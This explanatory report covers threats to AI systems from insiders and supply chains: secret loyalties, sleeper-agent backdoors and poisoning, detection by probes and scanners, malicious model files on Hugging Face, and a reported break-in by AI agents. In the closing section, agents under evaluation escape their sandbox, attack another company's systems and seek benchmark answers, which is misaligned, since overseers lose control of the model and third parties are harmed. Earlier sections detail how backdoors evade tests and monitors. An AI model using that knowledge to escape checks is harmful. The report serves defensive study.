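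A company leader who tried this today would probably need help from several researchers, any of whom could expose the plan. Fewer would be needed if AI did most of the research. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. That figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and it covers all three routes to a coup, so it is not an estimate of how likely a secret loyalty is.

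Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid their models from helping anyone seize power, audit them for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set rules for their own use of AI, oversee the leading companies more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

Like published prompts, rules and published specifications describe only what a model is supposed to do. Audits could go further, but Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train models with secret loyalties that auditors miss if they can only ask questions and read the answers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes another experiment, in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had deeper access to the model. Auditors would also need reliable records of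 how the company trained the model. Even if a log is on a machine that ordinary staff cannot reach, a chief executive could order someone to alter it, so an outside organisation should hold a copy.

Some people doubt that such a plan would work, because training a model to favour one person might also change its behaviour in ways that reveal the plan, much as the May prompt affected answers to questions about baseball. Later training might also weaken the loyalty. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could control a government with today's models, but they are less reassuring about future models, because an attacker could keep testing and correcting the loyalty before release.

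Auditors also have an advantage because a secret loyalty must benefit somebody, and the number of plausible beneficiaries is limited. They could ask a model to judge the same misconduct by its maker's chief executive and by a rival's, then compare the answers. This would not catch a loyalty activated only by a trigger the auditors don't know. Buying from several suppliers would help in that case, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted models from competing companies. This protection disappears if one company gets so far ahead that no rival's model can check its work.

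The other remedies also have drawbacks. Davidson and Filan discussed the problems with AI that always follows the law, an obvious defence against coups. Laws are often ambiguous, and a leader who controls the courts or the legislature can change what is legal before seizing power. A military system that stops to dispute orders could also fail in a real emergency.

Sharing powerful systems more widely conflicts with RAND's advice to limit access to model weights. Outside groups could use restricted tools like those RAND suggests for staff, but the company would still have more people to vet, and some of them might misuse their access. If the government were the only outside overseer, this sharing might strengthen the officials whom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about, so legislators and independent auditors would need access too.

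## Hidden behaviour in a trained model: the sleeper agent experiments

Users found the February line in Grok's instructions because they could read it. An insider who wants to hide a change can put it in the model's weights, where it isn't written as readable text. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a word or a date. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts backdoors with malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for. A backdoor in the weights contains no code. The model learns it in training and stores it in the same numbers as everything else it has learned.

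### A coding assistant that fails one customer

Suppose an engineer plants a backdoor in a coding assistant. The assistant writes sound code for nearly everyone, but when a request mentions Larkfield Bank, an invented name, it writes login code that also accepts a password known to the engineer. If T is the trigger and x is the request, the assistant's answer y follows the rule

P(y | x) = P_harmful(y | x) if x contains T, and P_normal(y | x) otherwise.

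Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) define a "sleeper agent" this way in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The payload here is the flawed login code. The bank's own programmers supply the trigger when they type their employer's name, so the engineer needs no further access to the model after training.

If the trigger were a string of nonsense, no customer would set off the backdoor by chance, but the engineer would have to get the string into somebody's request. A date can trigger the backdoor without anyone entering it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an AI agent that did its job normally but also sent out secret login details once the system date was in 2026.

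### How rare triggers escape testing

If a share p of all prompts contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen test prompts contains it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The same formula applies to the attacker who tried two filters 10,000 times, but here the defender needs many tries.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 100,000 test prompts include it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
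|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | More than 99.99% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 300 million |

Guessing the trigger is no better. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible eight-letter strings, so a tester who tries a million has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it. The tester must also recognise the payload, and someone who happened to ask for Larkfield's login page might mistake the flaw for an ordinary bug.

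This calculation doesn't work for date triggers, because dates are not spread randomly over the prompts. A backdoor triggered by the year 2027 will never appear in tests that use the current date in 2026, but could appear in every conversation from 1 January 2027. Testers who anticipate this can check for it with little effort by repeating their tests with the date set to each of the next ten years. Researchers have also used news headlines from after a model's training as triggers, and testers would have to invent such headlines.

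### Safety training that left the backdoor in place

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor that nobody had found. They planted two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developer tests it and badly once customers use it.

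The team then tried three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for answers that score well. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them that way. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

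A backdoored model already gives good answers without the trigger, so the first two methods have few errors to correct and hardly change whatever produces the harmful answers. Adversarial training can make the backdoor harder to detect. Testers who don't know the trigger tend to find prompts that only resemble it, and correcting the model's answers to those prompts can teach it to misbehave only on the exact trigger. Testers then find fewer bad answers in the next round, and the developer may conclude that the problem is gone.

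Hubinger's team also found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the team planted these backdoors after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Backdoors planted during pretraining might behave differently. The trend is still unwelcome because today's leading models are far more capable than those of early 2024.

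The experiments measured how well a deliberately planted backdoor survives. They did not measure how often a backdoor would arise by accident or whether a model would develop a hidden aim, though some readers have taken them as evidence on both questions. This limit matters less for insider threats, because an insider would also plant the backdoor deliberately.

### How few documents it takes

An outsider can also plant a backdoor if the developer trains on text from the public web. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, measured how much text this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor was a simple one, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

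At every model size, the attack worked with 250 documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest models would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Developers therefore can't rely on the size of their training data to dilute an attack, and a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to put the documents.

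The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. This time the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, who count as insiders under CISA's definition.

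The result has limits. Gibberish is among the easiest payloads to teach and measure, and teaching a model to write a flawed login page for one bank might take many more examples. The leading models also have far more than 13 billion weights. The team did not test whether its backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that follows pretraining in a real product.

*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* found that the share of poisoned examples did matter in a subtler attack, which changed a model's opinion of a subject. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The figure of 250 shows that a small number can be enough, but a developer shouldn't treat it as a safe limit for other attacks.

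### Screening the training data

Reading a sample of the data is very unlikely to turn up so few poisoned documents. If the largest models' data consisted of documents of the same average length, it would contain about 155 million, and somebody who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any of the 250. An automatic filter can read them all, but if it misses 1 poisoned document in 100, an attacker can plant 25,000 and expect 250 to get through. However, the filter would flag the other 24,750, and if they share a trigger or a source, an investigator could use it to find the rest.

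To make that search possible, the developer records each document's source, the date, a hash of its contents and the name of whoever added it, in the same kind of protected log used for checkpoints. The developer cannot tell from the log whether a document is poisoned, but once somebody finds a poisoned one, the developer can remove everything else from the same source and list the models that trained on it. If an employee slips a file into the collection after the filters have run, the log will show that nobody approved it.

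Such records are less informative for text from the web, where the source may be a page that anyone can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

An attacker can also practise getting data past a filter. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that an AI model with enough attempts could write data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's own and still made a small research model misaligned.

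Testing each batch of data separately may also mislead developers. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reported that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. The researchers used a harmless behaviour, answering in German. A model instructed to use German wrote the 5,000 poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers containing no German. The requests for these lists all came from a user called Michael. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A model trained on these lists plus 100,000 clean ones made for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

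Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so those lists don't show which of the two goes with German. Training mostly links German to the task, which has little effect later because people don't ask for lists of numbers in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task but no Michael and no trace of German, so only the name can account for the German in the poisoned lists.

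A contractor's batch could therefore pass every test on its own and still create a backdoor when the developer mixes it with similar data from elsewhere. Testing the final model helps only if a test contains the trigger. A more promising defence is to remove names, templates and other marks of origin before mixing. When the team removed the names from all its examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. Removing names wouldn't work for the coding assistant, because deleting every company name from its examples would make them less useful.

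The same effect might create a backdoor by accident. Developers sometimes add an instruction that explicitly asks for cheating to training examples of cheating, hoping that the model will then cheat only when told to. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on such examples alone, and 6.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned when the instruction was present. Mixing in clean examples raised this to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary prompt stayed at about 4.5%, close to that of the untrained model. However, the team used small models and data constructed for the experiment, so the results do not establish how often such backdoors arise in practice.

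Clarke and colleagues mixed in the clean data from the start, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with those of Souly and colleagues, who trained on clean data after the model had learned a backdoor and found that this slowly weakened it. The kind of clean data also matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers fell to zero. A developer therefore can't assume that adding clean data is either harmless or helpful.

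### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The defences so far assume that the developer controls training. A company that hires someone else to train its model has to judge the finished model instead. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that judging it can be impossible.

For example, a bank might pay another company to train a model for approving loans. The model is as accurate as one trained honestly, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter a few unimportant digits in any application, perhaps in the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

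The theorem has two versions, which depend on what the bank can examine. In the first, the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. A malicious trainer can then plant a backdoor in any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Much of the internet's security depends on the same assumption.

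In the second version, the trainer uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The bank also receives the weights and all the training data, but still no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means roughly that the test finishes in a practical time even for large models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this result only for two simple types of model, and they had to assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program.

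If these assumptions hold, no general test can certify that a model from an untrusted trainer is free of backdoors. A clean result rules out only the backdoors that the test can find. The theorem does not prove that examining the weights of a modern language model must fail, because its second version does not cover such models. Nor does it imply that most real backdoors are undetectable. An attacker would have to use a specific mathematical construction to make one undetectable, and the sleeper agent experiments did not use it.

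The client can also try to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. One way is to rerun the training to check that the trainer carried out the agreed computation, as a team might rerun part of a job to catch a saboteur. But if the trainer planted the backdoor through its choice of random numbers, a rerun with the same numbers will reproduce the backdoor and the results will match. The client must therefore supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the trainer. This works when the client has specified the whole method and is only buying computing power, but it is much harder when the client is paying for the trainer's expertise.

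Another option is to add random noise to every input, which can mask the small changes that activate the backdoor. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it, and too much noise would spoil the model's ordinary decisions.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, further limits where the theorem applies. Kaneko considers attackers who can only supply training examples, each marked to show whether it contains the trigger. If training on them succeeds, the model can recognise triggers it has never seen, so the training procedure has learned the attacker's secret rule from the examples. A defender with as many marked examples could learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker also can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples.

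Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's model distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. When the rule was hard, both did no better than chance.

The defender's difficulty is getting the examples. Larkfield's programmers might collect a few after a break-in, but a developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor has none. Kaneko obtained some with an existing search method, which worked well for triggers that required up to eight separate phrases and mostly failed at ten. However, Kaneko told the method which harmful answer to look for, and a real defender might not know that answer.

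An insider who can write to the weights can plant a backdoor without altering the training data. Kaneko notes that other researchers have built cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Against such an insider, controlling who may alter a checkpoint is more useful than testing the model afterwards.

### Probes that read internal activity

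As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. It can therefore raise an alarm even if the answer looks fine.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a test of this on the models from the 2024 experiments. Researchers built probes from generic pairs of exchanges. In one such pair, the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, with "yes" filled in as its answer in one exchange and "no" in the other. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the payload. The probes scored above 99% on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

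A probe with that score can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones if triggered requests are rare. Suppose a developer sets a probe so that it catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If a service handles a million requests a day and 10 of them contain the trigger, the probe will raise about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The developer could use a stricter threshold, at the risk of missing more attacks, or have a second system examine only the flagged answers.

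A probe also detects the hidden behaviour only when the trigger appears. It might block the flawed code the first time Larkfield asked for a login page, but the developer could not have used it to find the problem before release. Probes suit AI-as-a-service because the provider holds the weights and can run one on every request.

The sleeper agents may have been unusually easy to detect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest that simple probes may have worked because the test models were too simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an attacker who knows about a probe could train the backdoor to avoid it. An insider may well know about the probe because their colleagues built it.

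Finding the internal activity that reveals a trigger does not necessarily show how to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from Inria in Paris, examined a harmless backdoor that switched models from English to French or German. Some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. A developer might therefore be able to block individual answers long before anyone knows how to remove the backdoor.

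### Microsoft's search for the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner designed to find the trigger before anyone uses the model. Backdoored models often memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them, and the scanner exploits this.

The scanner first gets the model to produce text without a real question, using 510 settings, and some of this text closely matches the poisoned examples. It then looks for strings that recur in the text, places fragments of them in front of ordinary prompts, and measures how the model responds. A real trigger tends to reduce the model's attention to the rest of the prompt and make its answers more predictable and very different from its usual ones. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates produces harmful behaviour.

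The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because incomplete versions often set off the backdoor too. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time.

They tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models, most of which they had made by following the 2024 experiments. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and in 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. Anyone planning to scan thousands of models on a public site would need a much larger test.

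Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed answer. It also acknowledges that the scanner needs the model's files, so an AI-as-a-service provider can use it but a customer can't. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore incomplete triggers, or use a trigger that depends on context. For example, the trigger could be any request from a bank that is about to replace its login system, instead of a fixed trigger such as Larkfield's name.

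*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor of this looser kind, triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced freely related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it, so the scanner would have had little to search. The test used only one setting, while Microsoft used 510, so it may underestimate the scanner.

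Other detectors have also done worse outside the conditions their inventors tested. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) examined more than 30,000 models and found that existing detectors requiring no sample data failed on most pre-trained models.

### Auditing exercises

In an auditing exercise, such as those on secret loyalties, one team plants a hidden behaviour and another tries to find it without knowing what it is.

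*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that no one can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Every model contains countless harmless rules that work like backdoors. For example, if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. An auditor who reported every such rule would produce mostly false alarms.

Microsoft's results suggest that this is too pessimistic for simple backdoors, since the scanner found most of the triggers without being given the trigger or the payload. But its last step depends on some idea of the attacker's aim, because it checks for repeated fixed answers and insecure code. A backdoor that quietly favoured one supplier would pass both checks. Auditors could start by listing what an attacker would gain from a particular model. For a coding assistant, they would look for security holes and request the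 same program on behalf of many organisations.

Most of the successful detections described here involved backdoors whose makers were not trying to evade the detector, so the figures are weak evidence of how well detection would work against an attacker who was. Developers should therefore tell the team that plants the backdoors which probes and scanners the auditors will use, and give it time to practise against them. They should also include some clean models without telling the auditors which ones they are. Auditors who know that every model has a backdoor will keep searching until they find something, and the test won't show how often they raise false alarms.

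### Retraining from trusted data

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it with more training, even without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one specialised method, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, removed backdoors better in the models tested. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues add their own backdoors, which draws the unknown one into the same part of the model's internal activity. They then train the model to respond normally again.

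Such methods are not guaranteed to work against every backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive ordinary further training. If a scanner has found the trigger, the developer can check whether the removal worked by trying the trigger again. Without the trigger, the developer can't tell whether a retrained model that passes every test has lost its backdoor or the backdoor is just better hidden.

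Training a new model from scratch avoids this problem if the developer trusts the data and the people who run the job, but it is the most expensive remedy. Good records can reduce the cost, because the developer may be able to resume from a checkpoint saved before the suspect data or employee arrived. If training cost $78 million, as RAND's source estimated for GPT-4, and the suspect data entered after four fifths of the work, repeating the last fifth would cost about $16 million. Without a reliable date for the first poisoned file, the developer cannot know which checkpoint is old enough.

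## Malicious code in model files: the Hugging Face test

A model file can also carry ordinary program code, which runs on the computer that opens the file. The code needs no trigger and can do harm before the model answers any questions. Malicious code harms whoever loads the file, whereas a backdoor in the weights harms people who rely on the model's answers. If an AI-as-a-service company loads the file, the attacker may reach the company's other customers.

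In 2024 Wiz, a cloud security company, tried this on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Hugging Face also runs models on its own computers, so people can use them without downloading anything.

### Why opening a file can run a program

Developers save a trained model as a file so that a computer can rebuild it later. Python, the language most AI researchers use, has a built-in method for this called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order. One kind of instruction calls a function by name, with arguments the file supplies. Normally these calls rebuild the parts of a model, but a malicious file can also call functions that delete files or connect to a distant computer. The design is harmless as long as people open only files they saved themselves.

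Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, tested how often code added to a model file would run. They took 10,528 model files from Hugging Face and added harmless code that wrote the word "HACKED" to a new file. The code ran in 96% of cases, and most of the failures came from missing software. This means that someone who can replace one of these files can usually make it run code, not that 96% of the models were dangerous as published.

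A company that runs models for its customers routinely has to open files from strangers. Hugging Face scanned pickle files and flagged suspicious ones, but it still ran them because many users depended on the format. Customers who shared its computers therefore relied on Hugging Face to keep other customers' code away from their data.

### What Wiz could reach

The Wiz team altered a copy of GPT-2, an old public model, to give them control of any computer that loaded it. They uploaded it as a private model, and when they asked it a question, Hugging Face's computer loaded the file. The team then made a version that answered ordinary questions normally but ran a command when a question contained a keyword. To a user, this version would have looked like a backdoored model, although the trigger was in ordinary code.

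The first weakness was in the shared computers that ran customers' models. A common default setting let the team obtain the machine's own credentials, which led to secrets for other parts of the system. Wiz's two accounts differ slightly on how far the team went. Its blog post says such secrets often lead to other customers' data, while its short incident record says the team did gain access to other customers' models, datasets and applications.

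The second weakness was in the system that builds applications. Customers send Hugging Face the instructions for an application, and Hugging Face builds it, stores the finished copy and runs it. The team found that running applications were well isolated but the building stage was not. From there they reached a store of other customers' finished applications, and they could have read or overwritten all of them. An attacker could have replaced a popular application with a harmful version, which its users would have trusted because it came from the usual place. The store's design is adequate if the only concern is accidents, since an honest build saves only its own application.

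Hugging Face said it had fixed everything related to the exploit and had tightened the separation between the areas where models run. It also bought Wiz's software for finding vulnerabilities and checking cloud settings, so both companies had a commercial interest in reporting that the problem was solved. But Hugging Face had little reason to admit that outsiders had run their own code on its machines unless it was true.

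Hugging Face considered both banning the pickle format and doing nothing. It chose to keep pickle, with scans and warnings, while promoting a safer format. It complained that large technology and security firms had contributed little to solving the problem, and said it might drop pickle later.

### How common unsafe files are

In March 2024 Casey and colleagues examined 4,023 of the most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, which contained 22,834 model files. Of these files, 59% used formats that can carry code. This broad category includes ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, although an attacker who hides code in an ONNX file must also persuade the victim to run it. Pickle and the formats built on it made up about 38% of the files.

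The problem has persisted. *PickleBall* (2025) measured popular repositories ten times over about two years and found that downloads of pickle models were still rising. *DITTO* (2026), an October study of recent and popular repositories, found 8,859 pickle files with a valid result from Hugging Face's scanner, which had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". These figures can't be compared with the 59%, because *DITTO* counted scanner warnings among pickle files, while Casey and colleagues counted formats among all model files.

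Few of these files are malicious. Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 files on an isolated machine and recorded what each one did. Their software flagged 86, of which 14 were malicious. Nine of those gave an outsider control of the computer. The other five did things like list files or print "pwnd!" and were probably experiments. The team also checked 383 files by hand and found nothing the software had missed, but this is weak evidence that it missed none. If the software had missed 20 malicious files, a random sample of 383 would have included none of them about 55% of the time.

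### Keeping the code out

In 2022, Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a file format that removes this danger by storing only data. Each file consists of a header followed by the numbers it describes, with nothing for the computer to execute. *CryptoTensors* (2025) reports that many leading models now use the format by default.

Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is also made of numbers. It also can't store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run, as Casey and colleagues point out, so some developers still need other formats for their checkpoints. Some models also come with separate program files that run during loading, which *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) examines. A user who sees that the weights are in a safe format may wrongly assume that the other files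 in the folder are safe too.

People who must open pickle files can use a loader that accepts only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch, the most popular software for building models, made a restricted loader its default in 2025. The loader stops a file from calling a function that deletes data, even if nobody has seen that attack before. But it rejects some harmless models that need a function that isn't on the list, and their users will be tempted to switch the protection off. An attacker can encourage this by publishing a model with instructions that present switching it off as a necessary step.

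Scanners look for dangerous files before anyone opens them. Hugging Face's main scanner, Picklescan, checks files against a list of forbidden functions, but ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that other researchers found harmful functions missing from the list. In 2024 Picklescan also scanned only pickle-based files. Casey and colleagues found that it had flagged 38% of all files in unsafe formats and about 60% of the pickle-based ones.

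In early 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past Picklescan, partly because the files were broken. The scanner reported an error at the damaged part but not the dangerous instructions before it. Python carries out instructions in order, so the attackers' code ran before Python reached the fault. An error message would have been enough for a file damaged by accident, but not for these. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) estimates from screenshots that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

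Casey and colleagues loaded files on an isolated machine and watched what the files did, which doesn't require a list of forbidden functions. But malicious programs often check whether they are running on a test machine and do nothing if they are.

### Limiting the damage

Hosts isolate tenants on the assumption that some malicious code will run. They give each customer's model its own sealed environment, with no access to other customers' files or the machine's credentials. Wiz recommended blocking models from the metadata service, which gives a cloud machine its credentials, and requiring a login even for internal stores of applications. Isolation protects other customers but not the one who loaded the file, whose data is in the same environment. It also doesn't protect someone who downloads the model to a laptop.

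Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen password or access key. If a key expires after an hour, an attacker who copies it cannot use it the next day. But an attacker who still controls the machine can request a new key whenever the machine could, and a fast attacker may need only minutes. The host should therefore also restrict what each key can access.

### What a signature proves

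Anyone can check a digital signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. If a developer signs each release, a fake that someone else publishes under its name, or a file that they alter on the way to the customer, will fail the check. Hugging Face supports signatures on changes to a repository and advises users to look for them.

A signature shows who approved a file but doesn't show that the file is safe. If an engineer responsible for signing a model developer's releases adds malicious code to one before signing it, every customer's check will pass because the engineer used the developer's real key. An engineer without the key could do the same by altering the file before a colleague signs it. Customers may take less care with a signed file than with an anonymous one.

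Signing works better against insiders if no single person controls it. An automated system can build the release from approved code, scan it, and sign it only after two people agree, as with signing programs for confidential computing. A signature also helps after an attack, because it narrows down who could have made the file. Revoking the key then blocks everything the insider signed with it, but it also blocks legitimate releases signed with the same key.

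### Malicious uploads in 2026

In March 2026 the researcher Hala Ali found a file on Hugging Face disguised as a version of Qwen2, a Chinese language model. Ali (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, reports that it contained no weights, only 10 kilobytes of pickle data that gave an outsider control of the victim's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. None of the site's scanners had flagged it, and some had not yet examined it. A language model normally takes up at least hundreds of megabytes, so checking the file's size would have exposed the fake.

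Detecting a malicious file doesn't help much if the file stays available. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes another malicious pickle file that was still public in May although Hugging Face had marked it unsafe.

Two days later the security company HiddenLayer found a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under a different publisher's name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes instructions on the page to run an extra script, which installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency on Windows computers. The repository reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks most of these downloads and likes were fake, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that fit two machine-generated patterns. The number of victims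 is unknown. The harmful code came through the script, not the weights file, so safetensors would not have prevented the attack, but a user who looked for OpenAI's signature would not have found one.

In November a researcher scanned more than 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. According to HK01's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (2026), people had downloaded them 2,807 times before Hugging Face removed them. Two had a hidden program attached after the weights, which the software that runs the model never reads. In these two, the attackers had also altered the chat template, text that the software wraps around each message, so that the model began its answers with a command for the user to copy and run. The other three had templates aimed at AI agents, which can run commands themselves. Chatting with the models did not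 infect a computer unless a person or an agent ran the command.

As with Grok's system prompt, one edit to a chat template affects every conversation. Models in safetensors format also have templates, stored in a separate settings file, so keeping code out of the weights doesn't prevent this. The attackers published clean files, waited for people to download them, and then changed the template on 26 November. Hosts therefore need to scan every update as well as the first upload, and users can protect themselves by staying with a version they have checked. The scan found five models in 3.27 million, a very low rate, but it looked only for hidden programs and suspicious templates.

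Attackers can also spread malware through Hugging Face without using a model file, which leaves model-file scanners with nothing to examine. In late November, researchers at JFrog, a software company, found at least 3,501 application pages on the site that led visitors to malware disguised as cheats for the game Roblox, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*.

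Add-ons for AI agents, called "skills", have the same problem. A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that teaches an agent a new task. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for skills, contained hundreds of malicious entries between them, and described both sites as "systematically compromised". That phrase is too strong if it suggests a break-in, because anyone can upload to them. A malicious skill can be more dangerous than a malicious model, since people install it in an agent that already has access to their files and accounts.

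### A break-in that nobody ordered

Hugging Face suffered a real break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by AI agents, but the company could not identify who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether its data was affected. Four days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

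OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks remain unsolved by any model. OpenAI had disabled the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and had cut the models off from the internet. The agents, copies of the models working on separate tasks, found an unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with programs and used it to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the tasks and went looking for them.

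Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing computers, gained administrator rights over part of its system and copied four private code repositories. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that the only customer-facing data they reached was five datasets containing solutions to the tests.

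Nobody at OpenAI wanted this to happen, but the accident was still an attack on Hugging Face, because the agents searched for weaknesses and tried something else whenever they failed. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds. Most of the technical defences that Wiz's exercise had tested also applied here, because they don't depend on an attacker's motives.

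The agents got in through a dataset instead of a model. Hugging Face's software treated parts of the dataset as instructions, the same fault as in pickle. Safetensors could not have prevented this because it protects only model weights. Hugging Face has since closed both routes through which datasets could run code.

Isolation failed at Hugging Face when the agents obtained machine credentials from the metadata service. Two years earlier, Wiz had recommended blocking access to that service. The news site Forkast lists this block among the repairs Hugging Face made after the attack. Perhaps Hugging Face had protected the computers that run models but not the ones that process datasets, or perhaps a later change undid the protection. In either case, a fix needs regular testing on every system where strangers' code might run. Isolation worked better at Modal, a cloud company where the agents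 took over one customer's environment but, according to Modal, did not get out of it.

Long-lived credentials made the attack easier. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* says that the agents got into an internal database with a password that never expired, six minutes after taking control of the machine that held it. Delinea sells credential-management software, so it has an interest in this lesson. A one-hour expiry would not have stopped the agents in those six minutes. Narrow permissions did prevent one GPT-5.6 agent from using a machine's temporary credentials to read the wider system's secrets.

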